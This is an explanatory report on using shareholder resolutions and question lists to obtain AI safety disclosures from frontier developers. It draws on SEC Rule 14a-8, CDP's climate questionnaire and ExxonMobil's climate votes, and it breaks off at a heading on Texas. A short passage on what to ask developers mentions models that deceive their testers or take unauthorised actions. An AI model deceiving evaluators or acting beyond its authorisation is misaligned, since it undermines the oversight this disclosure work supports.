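# Shareholder resolutions and question lists as ways to obtain AI safety information

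## How a disclosure demand works

A disclosure demand is a request that a named company provide specified information by a stated date. For decades, pension funds, religious investors and campaign groups have sent companies such demands about pollution, labour conditions and human rights, often when no law required an answer. They now ask frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, what they know about the dangers of their products.

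Most disclosure demands use one of three tools. A shareholder resolution is a proposal that a shareholder puts to a vote at the company's annual meeting, often asking the board to publish a report. A wider proxy campaign urges shareholders to vote against sitting directors or to elect rivals. A question list is a standard set of questions that an organisation sends to many companies, so that readers can compare the answers and see which companies refused to answer. Only shareholders can propose resolutions or vote in director elections, but anyone can send a question list.

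US company law gives the board the power to run the business. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a short list of other matters. Few attend the meeting, so they vote by proxy, authorising someone else to cast their votes, after reading the proxy statement, in which the company sets out what they will vote on. A resolution missing from that document has little chance of passing. In 1942 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, began requiring companies to print shareholders' resolutions in it. According to *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the SEC reasoned that a company misled voters if it left out business it knew was coming. The modern version of the requirement, Rule 14a-8, is still in force, but *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) would abolish it. Opponents such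 as McRitchie (*Lobby Day*, 2026) were lobbying Congress against the plan in December.

### Filing a resolution

The ownership threshold for filing a shareholder resolution is low. The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* requires a filer to have continuously held at least $2,000 of the company's voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one year. For example, a fund that bought $30,000 of shares eighteen months ago can file, but a saver who has held $10,000 for two and a half years must wait another six months. Someone who first buys shares on the day a company lists cannot file for at least a year.

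These tests date from amendments the SEC adopted in 2020. Before then, holding $2,000 in shares for one year was enough. The amendments also stopped small holders from pooling their shares to reach a threshold, and required every filer to offer to meet with the company between 10 and 30 days after filing (SEC, *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8*, 2020).

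Each filer may submit one resolution per meeting, of at most 500 words including the argument for it. That is enough to name a subject and a few things a report should cover, but far too little for a questionnaire. The resolution must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If the company sent last year's statement on April 10, the deadline is December 11. The filer must keep the shares through the meeting and either present the resolution there or send someone who can. If the filer fails to appear without good cause, the company may refuse all of that filer's resolutions for the next two calendar years.

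### The company's grounds for leaving it out

A company that wants to omit a resolution must give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files the proxy statement, which in the example above means by January 20. The rule allows thirteen substantive grounds for omission. Some are narrow, such as personal grievances or the size of a dividend. Another is that the company has already "substantially implemented" the request. A company that relies on this ground has to describe what it already does, and that description can be informative.

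Most of the trouble comes from the "ordinary business" ground for omitting a resolution. Shareholders who meet once a year cannot sensibly decide whom to hire or which supplier to use, so a company may omit resolutions on such matters. It may also omit a resolution that micromanages by demanding intricate detail or imposing a particular method or timetable. Since 1976 the SEC has made an exception for resolutions on subjects of wide public importance, which "transcend the day-to-day business matters", a phrase repeated in SEC (2025) staff guidance. A company may still omit a resolution on such a subject if the resolution micromanages.

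The SEC's standard for whether an issue is important enough has changed with the party in the White House. Between 2021 and early 2025, SEC staff asked whether the issue mattered to society. Under guidance they issued in February 2025, it must matter to the particular company, so a climate resolution might pass the test at an energy company and fail it at a software company. This narrower test may hinder AI safety resolutions less than others, since it is hard to argue that the safety of a frontier developer's models is peripheral to the company.

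A better argument for a developer would be that choosing which models to release is the essence of its business. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Wal-Mart omit a resolution about board oversight of products such as guns, on the ground that choosing what to sell is the essence of a retailer's business. Much then depends on the resolution's wording. In 2019, SEC staff let one company omit a resolution asking for annual reporting on short-, medium- and long-term emissions targets aligned with the Paris climate agreement, but refused to let another omit one asking for a report on whether and how it planned to cut its contribution to climate change. By analogy, a resolution asking how the board decides on a release is less likely to be omitted than one dictating the test a model must pass.

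Until November 2025, SEC staff judged these disputes. A company would ask for a no-action letter, which said staff would not object if it left the resolution out. The letters were not binding, but both sides usually accepted them. In the 2025 season staff turned down 89 of the 290 requests they answered, according to Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). They then stopped judging the merits of nearly all requests, and on August 14, 2026 they stopped replying altogether, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* by Keel, May and colleagues. The company must still file its reasons, but a shareholder who disputes them now has to sue, as six did in the 2026 season.

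Companies excluded resolutions at about the same rate after they gained new freedom to do so. Gibson Dunn counted 640 resolutions in the 2026 season, of which companies excluded 166, or 26%, compared with 25% of 802 the year before.

### Negotiation and withdrawal

Many filers submit a resolution to get the company to talk to them, and never want a vote. If the company agrees to all or part of the request, the filer drops the resolution, which is called a negotiated withdrawal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Shareholders Surprised By Company Engagement Post-SEC Flight* (2026), companies negotiate because they fear lawsuits, campaigns against their directors and damage to their reputation, while filers would rather take a partial concession than reveal how few shareholders agree with them. Filers of any political leaning can use this method. In 2026, the conservative National Legal and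 Policy Center used it to get Goldman Sachs, Deere and American Express to drop diversity criteria from how they choose directors.

The promises vary a good deal in quality. ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026), a season review by a coalition of activist investors, lists 58 agreements out of 436 resolutions. The home builder Toll Brothers, which had never disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, agreed to report named categories of them for three years, so anyone can later check whether it has done so. The credit bureau Equifax agreed to disclose information on the "risks and opportunities" of its use of AI, and the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health agreed to "expand its disclosure on AI-related matters". As summarised there, almost any publication would satisfy these two promises.

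Outsiders often cannot check even that much, because there is no central register of settlements and many stay private. The totals also disagree. Gibson Dunn counts 46 withdrawals across the whole market in 2026, fewer than ICCR reports for its own members, and warns that its data can miss unannounced deals. Withdrawals still appear to have fallen since 2025. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026) reports 54 withdrawn environmental and social resolutions by the end of June, against 132 a year earlier, and attributes most of the drop to fewer filings.

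### The vote

If negotiation fails, the resolution goes into the proxy statement, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it. Large investors face hundreds of these votes each year, and many buy advice from proxy advisers, firms that research the resolutions and recommend how to vote. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, hold more than 90% of the market. How much they influence results is uncertain, because investors tend to pick an adviser whose policies they already like. Their influence may also be fading. ISS used to generally support some types of climate and human rights resolutions, but now judges all of them case by case. Glass Lewis will stop issuing a single set of standard recommendations in 2027, according to *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*.

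The vote is nearly always advisory, meaning its result does not legally bind the board. State law leaves business decisions to directors, so filers phrase resolutions as requests. Shareholders can pass binding bylaws, but Delaware's highest court limits these to how a company makes decisions and leaves the decisions themselves to the board.

Most resolutions also lose. Gibson Dunn put average support in 2026 at 34.4% for resolutions on corporate governance, 11.7% for environmental ones and 5.6% for social ones. Resolutions opposing companies' environmental and diversity programmes get almost no support. Without them, the averages are 15.5% for environmental resolutions and 9.4% for social ones.

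A low vote can keep a subject off later ballots. A company may omit a resolution on substantially the same subject if the latest vote fell below 5% after one attempt in the past five years, below 15% after two, or below 25% after three or more. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) puts the median vote for AI resolutions at about 10%. A resolution that wins 10% each time can return after its first vote, but after the second the company can exclude the subject until three calendar years have passed. The rule applies no matter who files, so one shareholder's careless resolution can block a better one from another.

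### Why a losing resolution can still work

In the best-known early case, Campaign GM, activists filed nine resolutions at General Motors in 1970. Two reached a vote, one to add three seats to the board and the other to create a shareholders' committee that would report on the company's record on air pollution and vehicle safety. Both failed, each with less than 3% of the vote. Within months, General Motors appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees to supervise its environmental and social efforts. Given the timing, the campaign may have contributed to these changes, but nobody can prove it, and the company was also under public pressure from other directions.

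A resolution can produce information before anyone votes, because a board that opposes it will normally explain why in the proxy statement. The SEC's anti-fraud rule forbids materially false or misleading statements there, so claiming that the company already does what the resolution asks is riskier than it would be in a press release. After the vote, the shareholders who supported the resolution still hold their shares and can vote in director elections. Glass Lewis has expected boards to respond in some way once support passes 30%, well short of a majority.

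A majority vote does not guarantee that a company will carry out a resolution. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the rate at which companies carried out majority-backed resolutions nearly doubled after 2002, but only to a little over 40%.

### Campaigns against directors

Shareholders whose requests are refused can campaign against the people who refused them. The least expensive way is to urge others to vote against a director, often the chair of the governance committee. This used to have almost no effect because, under the older plurality standard, a director with no opponent could win with a single vote. By 2017, nearly 90% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had adopted a majority standard. An unopposed director at these companies can suffer an embarrassing defeat, though defeated directors do not always leave promptly.

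Running a rival candidate is a much bigger undertaking. The challengers ordinarily pay for their own campaign. Most large companies now also offer "proxy access", which lets shareholders place a nominee on the company's own ballot, commonly if they have owned 3% of the shares for three years. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion.

Director votes have so far been a mild threat in disputes over disclosure. ISS warned before the 2026 season that it might oppose directors whose companies excluded resolutions without a clear explanation, but it opposed none for that reason.

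### Question lists

A question list has no legal force, and a company doesn't have to publish or answer it. But the sender doesn't need shares or an annual meeting, so the list can go to a privately held company as easily as to a listed one. It can also include dozens of questions, while a resolution is limited to 500 words.

A disclosure demand puts pressure on companies by letting others compare their responses. Suppose ten developers are asked, "Who can stop the release of a model?" Seven name a committee, two reply that they take safety seriously, and one does not reply. When the responses are published together, the seven answers make it awkward for the other three companies to claim that the information is confidential or too costly to collect, and journalists, customers and investors can cite the one company's failure to reply. This works only if the sender publishes the refusals along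 with the answers and enough companies reply that silence is unusual, which it would not be if eight of the ten ignored the letter.

Question lists also have problems that resolutions do not. When the sender scores the answers, companies learn to write answers that score well, and a company with a well-staffed disclosure department can outscore a safer competitor. The response rate, the share of companies that answer at all, doesn't measure the quality of the answers, though it is easy to count and tempting to celebrate.

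### Judging the answer

A published reply can be worth a great deal or nothing. Five questions sort the cases:

1. **Was the demand answered?** A company can publish forty pages on a neighbouring subject. What counts is whether the reply addresses the thing requested, by the date requested.
2. **Was the answer specific?** A specific answer could turn out to be wrong. "We test our models rigorously" could hardly ever be; "we tested this version for nine days before release" could.
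3. **Was it true?** This often takes years to establish, and the evidence tends to come from a lawsuit, a leak or an accident. An answer can also mislead through what it omits while every sentence in it is accurate.
4. **Could outsiders check it?** A true statement that nobody can verify asks the reader for trust, which is what the demand was meant to replace. Checking needs raw data, a repeatable method, or an independent examiner with real access and the freedom to publish.
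5. **Did conduct change?** Disclosure is usually a means to something else. Here the difficulty is cause, since companies change course for many reasons and seldom credit their critics.

Disclosure and changes in a company's conduct don't always go together. General Motors changed its board without giving Campaign GM the committee or the report it had asked for. A company can also publish excellent figures for years without changing what it does.

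### What there is to ask an AI developer

Disclosure demands to frontier developers concern six kinds of information, of which test results are the most technical. Before a release, developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people testing it. A score is of little use unless the reader also knows which version was tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the dangerous ability.

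Besides the results, a demand can cover the safety framework, which is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A developer may also write a risk report, in which it argues how likely its models are to cause serious harm and why. The most revealing question about either document is whether it has ever led the developer to accept a setback, such as a delayed launch.

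Incidents are cases in which a model caused harm, nearly caused harm, or did something nobody had authorised. Any count of them depends on what the developer calls an incident and how hard it looks for them. Security mostly concerns the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. A company has a legitimate reason to withhold details about its security, because they would help a thief. The most a demand can reasonably seek may be an outside auditor's published conclusion.

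Internal use of a model is easier to overlook than its public release. Developers use models for their own coding and research before releasing them, so a disclosure published only at release comes after they have already taken some of the risk.

The sixth and simplest kind of information is who can stop a release, whether that person or committee can overrule the chief executive, and whether they have ever done so. Disclosing this would not reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The request has a fair chance of surviving the ordinary business objection because it concerns board oversight and leaves the choice of tests to management. It also fits easily into 500 words.

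## The CDP climate questionnaire

One of the oldest and largest question lists began on 31 May 2002, when the Carbon Disclosure Project, a small London organisation now called CDP, wrote to the world's 500 largest listed companies on behalf of 35 investors. It asked what climate change might cost or earn them, and how much greenhouse gas they emitted. The companies had six months to reply, though no law required them to. In its announcement, CDP argued that a joint request would cost companies less than separate ones.

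By the final count in CDP's second report, 235 of the 500 companies (47%) answered the questionnaire. Dickinson (2003), in *Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP)*, an earlier set of slides by the project's coordinator, gave a "72% response rate", but the breakdown in the slides shows that only 45% had answered by then. The 72% also included 67 companies that had said they would not respond and ten that had said greenhouse gases were not an issue for them.

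A second request, backed by 95 investors, followed in November 2003, and 293 companies (59%) answered. At least twelve companies ignored it even though the signatories owned more than 10% of their shares.

The number of investors rose for years and has since fallen. It was 315 in CDP's *Carbon Disclosure Project Report 2007* and 827 in the World Economic Forum's undated profile, *CDP*. In 2025 it was 640, with $127 trillion in assets, according to CDP's *Keeping Pace*. For 2026, CDP lists just over 540 investors, who are asking more than 43,000 organisations to answer.

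More than 22,100 companies answered in 2025, about 4,400 of them for the first time. Dividing that total by 43,000 would not give a response rate, because the two numbers come from different years and many companies answer because a customer asked or because they volunteered. Nearly 11,000 of the 2025 answers came from small and medium-sized businesses, which fill in a shorter form. A count from December 2022 is a better guide to how many companies stay silent. Insurance Journal's *‘Far Too Many’ Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* (2022) reports that more than 29,500 companies had either not replied or replied with too little to score, so one more refusal attracts little notice.

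### What CDP asks and how it scores the answers

Each year the investors put their names to a "Letter to the Board", which CDP sends to senior people at every company on the list. The questionnaire that came with the 2003 letter had only nine questions. Three of them were:

- "Do you allocate responsibility for managing climate change related issues?" If so, the company had to give the person's job title.
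- "What is the quantity of annual emissions of the six main GHGs", or greenhouse gases, from the company's own operations?
- "Do you measure the emissions generated by your supply chain?"

For most of the questions, a company that answered no also had to say whether it planned to do the thing in question, and when, which gave investors something to check the following year. Companies had to say how they measured their emissions and whether anyone had audited the figures. CDP told those without good data that a best guess was better than no reply. Only one company named its chief executive in answer to the question about responsibility.

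The modern questionnaire is far longer. Every company gets the climate questions, and some also get questions on forests and water, or on their own industry. Companies answer through an online portal between June and October. Companies that investors have asked to respond must pay a fee, which is at least $3,250 in North America in 2026, according to CDP's *FAQs*.

CDP then grades each answer, mostly by computer, though trained outside scorers read the free text. A company gets a D for reporting reasonably completely, a C for understanding how environmental problems relate to its business, a B for managing them, and an A for following what CDP considers best practice. To move up a level, a company needs enough points and must meet a set of "essential criteria". So a company with an ambitious emissions target and a detailed plan stays at D if it misses one essential criterion for a C. In the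 December 2026 results, 5% of the companies assessed got an A for climate and a quarter got a C or D, according to Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026).

CDP marks a company "Did not disclose" if investors asked it to respond and it sent nothing, or too little to score. Until a few years ago, CDP gave such companies an F. The new wording is fairer, since readers can't conclude anything for certain about a company's emissions from its silence, but an F probably embarrassed companies more.

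Large customers can send the same questions to their suppliers, and more than 270 did so in 2025. *Keeping Pace* puts the number of suppliers asked at about 45,000, while CDP's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) gives a figure of over 60,000. A customer's request is likely to matter more to a supplier than a shareholder's, because the customer can take its orders elsewhere.

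### Writing to the companies that stayed silent

A general letter is easy to ignore, so CDP also runs a Non-Disclosure Campaign, in which investors pick companies that have not answered and write to them by name. One investor leads contact with each company, and others co-sign the letters. In 2026, more than 80 lead investors and 172 co-signers are writing to over 740 companies.

In a July 2025 press release, CDP (2025) reported that companies were 2.5 times as likely to disclose if investors contacted them. For forest questions in the 2024 campaign, the ratio was 6.8, according to Sustainable Investor's *CDP*. But most of the contacted companies did not respond in 2020, when investors wrote to 1,025 companies and only 206 (20%) answered, as CDP Turkey reported. If the 2.5 ratio had held that year, about 8% of the companies that got no personal letter would have answered.

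One of CDP's own figures is much better than this but almost certainly wrong. According to CDP's *Non-Disclosure Campaign*, a web page about the 2026 campaign, 1,314 companies disclosed for the first time as part of the 2025 campaign. An earlier version of the page gives 1,316 as the number of companies that investors *asked*. The figures for each subject differ by exactly one company between the two versions. Whoever updated the page seems to have mistaken the number of companies asked for the number that disclosed.

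The comparison between companies that got a letter and those that did not has a more basic weakness, because the investors choose which companies to write to. They are likely to pick companies where they hold large stakes or already know someone, and some of those companies might have answered without a letter.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 companies have never answered, and letters from investors have no effect on them. Of these companies, 200 are nearly ready, and 40% of those will answer this year. Only 5% of the other 800 will. Investors write to 100 companies from each group. Of the 200 companies that got a letter, 45 answer, or 22.5%. Of the 800 that did not, 75 answer, or 9.4%. The companies that got a letter were 2.4 times as likely to answer, even though the letters had no effect.

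Investors may instead target the most reluctant companies, in which case CDP's ratio understates the effect. CDP could cheaply measure the effect without selection bias by having investors nominate twice as many companies as they can write to, then choosing at random which ones they contact. This would work with a thousand companies, but not with the handful that build frontier AI models.

### How good the answers are

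CDP warned in its second report that the answers were "self-reported, non-verified", and that its ranking of the fifty best replies gave more weight to how companies managed carbon than to whether they emitted less of it. Five oil and gas companies, including BP and ChevronTexaco, made the list because CDP picked the best replies within each industry. CDP also found "disconnects" between some companies' answers and their publicly known positions on climate change.

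*Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) compared what 56 large technology companies disclosed to CDP with their own corporate reports. It also estimated the supply chain emissions that the companies had counted only partly or not at all. The corporate reports left out some 390 million tonnes for 2019, about half of the total and roughly Australia's annual emissions. CDP's standard question got some companies to disclose more than they chose to publish themselves. But this also means that a company can give two different totals for the same year, and a reader who sees only one will not know that the other differs. The largest gaps were in the supply chain, where companies depend heavily on estimates, so the true total is uncertain.

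A company can also stop mentioning something that has gone badly. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, used CDP answers to follow 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies (8%) missed their targets. Another 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their targets without reporting a final result. Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, its environmental ratings, or the number of environmental resolutions that shareholders filed. Investors had asked for and received the targets, but mostly failed to notice how they turned out. It is hard to blame the questionnaire for that, but companies can drop promises more easily if a question list doesn't cover those made the year before.

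Doda, Gennaioli and colleagues (2016), in *Are Corporate Carbon Management Practices Reducing Corporate Emissions?*, compared the carbon management practices companies reported to CDP with their emissions. They found little compelling evidence that the common practices reduced emissions, though poor data or a delay before the practices took effect could explain this result.

According to CDP's guidance, a score reflects the quality and maturity of a company's disclosure "rather than absolute environmental performance". An A therefore doesn't prove that a company's emissions are low or falling, although companies that advertise their A grades would like customers to think it does.

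CDP nevertheless argues that disclosure and better conduct go together. It reports that "leading" European companies cut their emissions about 60% faster than their peers over the past year. CDP Turkey reports that the share of companies with a process for assessing environmental risks rose from 59% in 2018 to 88% in 2025. Neither figure shows that answering the questionnaire caused the change. Companies that take climate change seriously are more likely both to cut emissions and to score well, and CDP's scoring rewards them for having targets. The second figure may partly reflect companies learning which answers CDP favours.

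Comparing scores over time is risky too. The consultancy Anthesis says CDP retroactively changed some of its 2024 scoring thresholds, so a company's grade could change even if the company stayed the same.

Outsiders now find it harder to check companies' answers. In 2007 anyone could read every company's response for free. Until the end of 2024 anyone with a CDP login could still read a limited number of public responses, usually twenty. Since then, according to CDP, most people other than its paying members, investors and past respondents have needed a data licence, though journalists can ask its press office. Anyone can still view the grades of companies that agree to publish them for free, but a grade without the answer behind it is the least useful part of the disclosure, because nobody can compare it with the company's other statements.

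CDP's finances may push it further in this direction. It charges companies to answer and offers paying members a review of their draft before they submit it, which helps them get a higher score from CDP. In June 2026 the investment firm Permira (2026) announced a plan to split CDP in two. A commercial business backed by Permira would run the questionnaire and sell the data, and a charity would keep a stake in the business and help set the methods. The deal still needed approval from regulators, including the Charity Commission.

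### From questionnaire to law

Several of the 2003 questions now appear in binding rules, although CDP was only one of the organisations pressing for those rules. From 2007 it hosted the Climate Disclosure Standards Board, which worked on bringing climate information into ordinary financial reports. In 2015 the world's main financial regulators set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), whose recommendations cover how companies govern, plan for, manage and measure climate risk. CDP rewrote its climate questionnaire to follow these recommendations from 2018, as AP-PLAT's *CDP (formerly Carbon Disclosure Project)* records.

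The International Sustainability Standards Board, whose parent organisation absorbed CDP's standards body in 2022, then turned much of this into a reporting standard, IFRS S2. It requires companies to say who oversees climate risk, how much they and their supply chains emit, and what targets they have set. CDP's 2003 questionnaire had similar questions on all three topics, including a request for details of companies' emissions targets. CDP adapted its 2024 questionnaire to match the standard, according to KPMG (2024), so companies can use much of the same work for both.

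IFRS S2 binds companies only where a government adopts it. In 2025, Australia began requiring its largest companies to produce climate reports based on the standard, and Britain has phased in compulsory reporting based on the TCFD recommendations since 2021. The European Union and the US federal government have retreated. The EU passed broader reporting rules but agreed in December 2025 to limit them to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in 2025, before any company had to comply. California passed a law in 2023 requiring companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their own emissions from 2026 and those of their supply chains from 2027.

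Many large companies still have no general legal duty to answer questions that CDP first asked more than twenty years ago. If they don't answer, CDP can do little more than mark them "Did not disclose". Where the law does impose a duty, companies must answer and can be penalized for false figures.

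## Climate resolutions at ExxonMobil and other companies

CDP can do little when a company doesn't answer its questions, but shareholders can propose a resolution on whether the company should disclose the information and put it to a vote. At ExxonMobil, the largest US oil company, shareholders proposed such resolutions for decades before they won a vote.

### Twenty-five years of defeats

Religious investors began asking Exxon about greenhouse gases in 1988. By 2015 shareholders had filed 62 climate resolutions there, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon's Gamble*. Forty reached a vote, and none passed. Investors filed some of them repeatedly, including a request for company-wide emissions goals first filed in 1990. At Chevron and ConocoPhillips, all 43 resolutions that reached a vote also failed.

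The early filers, including a Dominican nun named Patricia Daly, first made a moral case and later added a financial one. If governments restricted carbon emissions severely enough, oil companies might have to leave as much as a third of the world's oil reserves in the ground, and their shareholders would bear the loss. Even investors who didn't care about the climate could therefore want to know how much of Exxon's oil was at risk.

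Exxon first responded in March 2014, after two years of resolutions on the subject. Its report found no risk to the company, largely because Exxon expected developing countries to need more energy, according to *ExxonMobil's Climate Risk Report*, a critique from an energy research institute (Hipple and Sanzillo, 2018).

### The 2017 majority

Two large investors tried again in December 2015, the month governments drafted the Paris climate agreement. The New York State Common Retirement Fund, a public pension fund, and the Church Commissioners, who manage investments for the Church of England, filed a resolution asking what would happen to Exxon's oil and gas if governments held global warming to 2°C. Exxon asked the SEC for permission to exclude the resolution, and the SEC refused in March 2016, according to a Church of England timeline.

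The resolution won 38.2% of the vote that May. No earlier climate resolution at Exxon had won more than 31.2%, as Inside Climate News reported in *Exxon Rejects Shareholder Requests to Address Climate Change*. A resolution asking Exxon to commit to the 2°C goal won only 18.5% on the same day, so investors holding more than half of the shares voted for the information request did not vote for the policy.

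In 2017 the two investors filed the resolution again, this time with co-filers who managed more than $5 trillion, according to the Church of England. ISS and Glass Lewis recommended voting for it. Olson's *Exxon Shareholders Pressure Company on Climate Risks* cites people familiar with the votes who said that Exxon's two largest shareholders, Vanguard and BlackRock, voted for it. The resolution won 62.1% of the vote, according to ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2017 Proxy Voting Results* (2017). Requests on the same ballot for reports on methane emissions and lobbying won 38.7% and 27.5%.

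The vote was advisory, and Exxon did not agree to publish anything until the New York fund had filed the resolution for a third year. Exxon agreed in December 2017, three days before the deadline for the next meeting's resolutions (Fortune, 2017), and the fund then withdrew its resolution. The report resulted from both the majority vote and the prospect of another, but anyone counting outcomes for the 2018 season would list the resolution as a negotiated withdrawal.

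### What Exxon published

In its *2018 Energy & Carbon Summary*, published in February 2018, ExxonMobil averaged the growth rates for each fuel across 13 computer models from a study coordinated at Stanford University. Each model projected how the world might use energy while limiting warming to 2°C. At the average rates, oil demand would fall from 95 million barrels a day in 2016 to about 78 million in 2040, while demand for natural gas would rise.

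Exxon then compared demand with supply. Oil fields produce less as they age, so without new investment the world's existing supply would drop to about 17 million barrels a day by 2040. Even in the model with the lowest oil demand, the world would use 53 million. Exxon expected to have produced more than 90% of its proved reserves, some 20 billion barrels of oil and gas, by 2040. It concluded that "these reserves face little risk".

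This argument shows that Exxon could find buyers for its oil, but not at what price. If a barrel cost $45 to produce, Exxon would earn $25 by selling it at $70 but only $5 by selling it at $50. Exxon wrote that an outside forecaster's prices for a 2°C world fell within the range it used to test its investments, but it did not estimate how much value its reserves would lose at those prices.

The company was vaguer about another 71 billion barrels that it had found but not yet counted as proved. It wrote that some higher-cost fields might never go ahead, but that it could not identify which ones. It also said that the undeveloped oil most likely to become unattractive made up less than 5% of the carrying value of its property, plant and equipment. That figure is only partly reassuring, because carrying value mostly reflects past spending, and a company has spent little so far on an undeveloped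 field, however much profit shareholders expect from it.

The investors who had asked for the report gave it a mixed reception. In Proxy Preview's *Exxon Still in Climate Denial Despite Shareholder Calls for Strategy*, Patrick Doherty of the New York comptroller's office, which runs the pension fund, welcomed it as Exxon's most complete disclosure so far on the effects of climate change. He also said it contained too many generalisations, made optimistic assumptions about demand for fossil fuels, and lacked a detailed analysis of how Exxon's own portfolio would fare. Carbon Tracker, a research group that studies climate risk for investors, objected that the models were old and used dated technology costs, and called the disclosure "inadequate" as a reply to the resolution.

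Hipple and Sanzillo went further and wrote that the report did not address a 2°C scenario at all. That is too harsh, since Exxon spent several pages on one. They more convincingly pointed out that shareholders had asked in the resolution how such a future would affect Exxon's finances, not how likely it was. Hipple and Sanzillo wanted a list of individual assets with their values and production schedules.

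### Judging the 2018 report

Exxon only partly met the resolution's demands. The resolution asked it to "analyze the impacts on ExxonMobil's oil and gas reserves and resources" and to address the financial risks. Exxon analyzed the impacts in outline and largely skipped the financial risks. The resolution also asked for a new assessment every year. Exxon published one in 2019, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comparison of 2019, 2018 ExxonMobil Energy and Carbon Summary Report* (2019) found that all of its energy assumptions came unchanged from the 2018 report.

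Some of the answer was specific enough that in 2040 anyone with Exxon's production figures will be able to check whether it has produced 90% of the reserves it held at the end of 2016. But the claim of "little risk" could hardly ever turn out to be wrong, because Exxon did not say how much loss would be more than a little.

It is hard to tell whether the answer was true, since most of it concerns the next two decades. It also relied on Exxon's own valuation of its assets, which the SEC and two state attorneys general were investigating when the report came out. The SEC closed its inquiry later in 2018 without taking action. In December 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that Exxon had misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of climate policy, but neither outcome shows that the 2018 forecast was sound.

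The Stanford study was public, so outsiders could check the demand figures, but not how profitable each field would be at lower prices, which mattered most to shareholders. Doherty sent Exxon a letter with further questions in the spring. When Kerber and Scheyder asked about the letter for *Pension fund leader presses Exxon for more climate details* (2018), a spokesman replied that Exxon valued input from all its shareholders.

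There was little sign that Exxon's conduct changed. It spent more than two hours on climate change and renewable technology at its investor day in March 2018, which it had never done before, but it still had no targets for cutting its emissions. The New York fund and the Church Commissioners therefore filed a resolution asking for Paris-aligned targets, which the Church of England called "the first of its kind at ExxonMobil". SEC staff let Exxon omit this resolution in 2019, although the company had earlier failed to exclude one asking about its risks.

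### Replacing the directors

With that resolution off the ballot, the two investors announced they would vote against every Exxon director at the May 2019 meeting, as BloombergQuint's *Exxon Directors Face Shareholder Revolt Over Climate Change* reported. Nobody had put forward other candidates, and all the directors kept their seats.

Engine No. 1, an investment firm that opened in December 2020, owned 0.02% of Exxon. Its argument was mainly financial. It said Exxon had performed badly and had no credible plan for making profits in a world that used less carbon. In January 2021 it nominated four people for the board, according to CHEManager (2021). *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) recounts that Exxon responded by appointing three new directors of its own, one of them the former head of Malaysia's state oil company, to deflect the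 challenge.

Three of Engine No. 1's nominees, all with experience in energy or related technology, won seats on the twelve-member board. The former head of the Malaysian company lost the seat he had just taken (ExxonMobil, 2021). Engine No. 1 owned so few shares that it needed the votes of far larger investors to win. Shareholders also passed two resolutions on lobbying, with 55.6% and 63.8% of the vote, according to *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (Grossman and Stronski, 2021). In the second, they asked whether Exxon's lobbying fitted the goals of the Paris agreement.

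It is hard to say how much the new directors changed. In January 2022 Exxon announced an ambition to bring emissions from its own operations to net zero by 2050. That goal excludes emissions from the fuel its customers burn, which make up most of the emissions from oil. *New York State Common Retirement Fund takes action to protect New Yorkers* (Sanzillo, 2024) reports that the New York fund announced in February 2024 that it was selling its Exxon shares because the company's transition plan did not meet its standards. A fund that sells its shares also gives up its right to file resolutions and to vote.

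### The lawsuit against Arjuna Capital and Follow This

Support for a resolution asking Exxon to set emissions targets in line with the Paris agreement fell from 28% in 2022 to about 10% in 2023, according to International Intrigue's *US oil majors reject climate change proposals*. Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group, and Arjuna Capital, a US investment firm, filed another resolution for the 2024 meeting, asking for faster emissions cuts.

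Exxon had an obvious ground for excluding the resolution, since the 2023 vote fell below the 15% support that a subject needs after two votes to be resubmitted. In the past Exxon would have asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, but in January 2024 it sued both filers in a federal court in Texas. It asked the judge to declare that it could exclude the resolution because of the earlier votes and because the request concerned ordinary business.

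The two filers withdrew the resolution within weeks, but Exxon continued the case, arguing that they might file again. In May the judge, Mark Pittman, dismissed the claim against Follow This because his court had no jurisdiction over the Dutch group, but he let the claim against Arjuna proceed. Arjuna then promised not to file any more climate resolutions at Exxon. That left nothing to decide, so Pittman dismissed the rest of the case in June.

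The court therefore never ruled on whether Exxon could have left the resolution out. Exxon got what it wanted anyway, and other small filers could see that they might be sued in federal court over a resolution. Defending such a lawsuit costs far more than the few thousand dollars of shares needed to file one.

Some investors tried to punish the board for suing, but the company's directors won re-election at the May meeting. A manager at the campaign group Majority Action said the results suggested that the largest asset managers had probably sided with Exxon (Net Zero Investor, *Exxon shareholders vote to back the board*). By March 2026, shareholder resolutions had "all but disappeared" from the company's meetings (Grogan-Fenn, 2026, *ExxonMobil*). The lawsuit may have deterred filers, but falling support for resolutions and the SEC's changing rules would also have discouraged them.

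### The move to Texas

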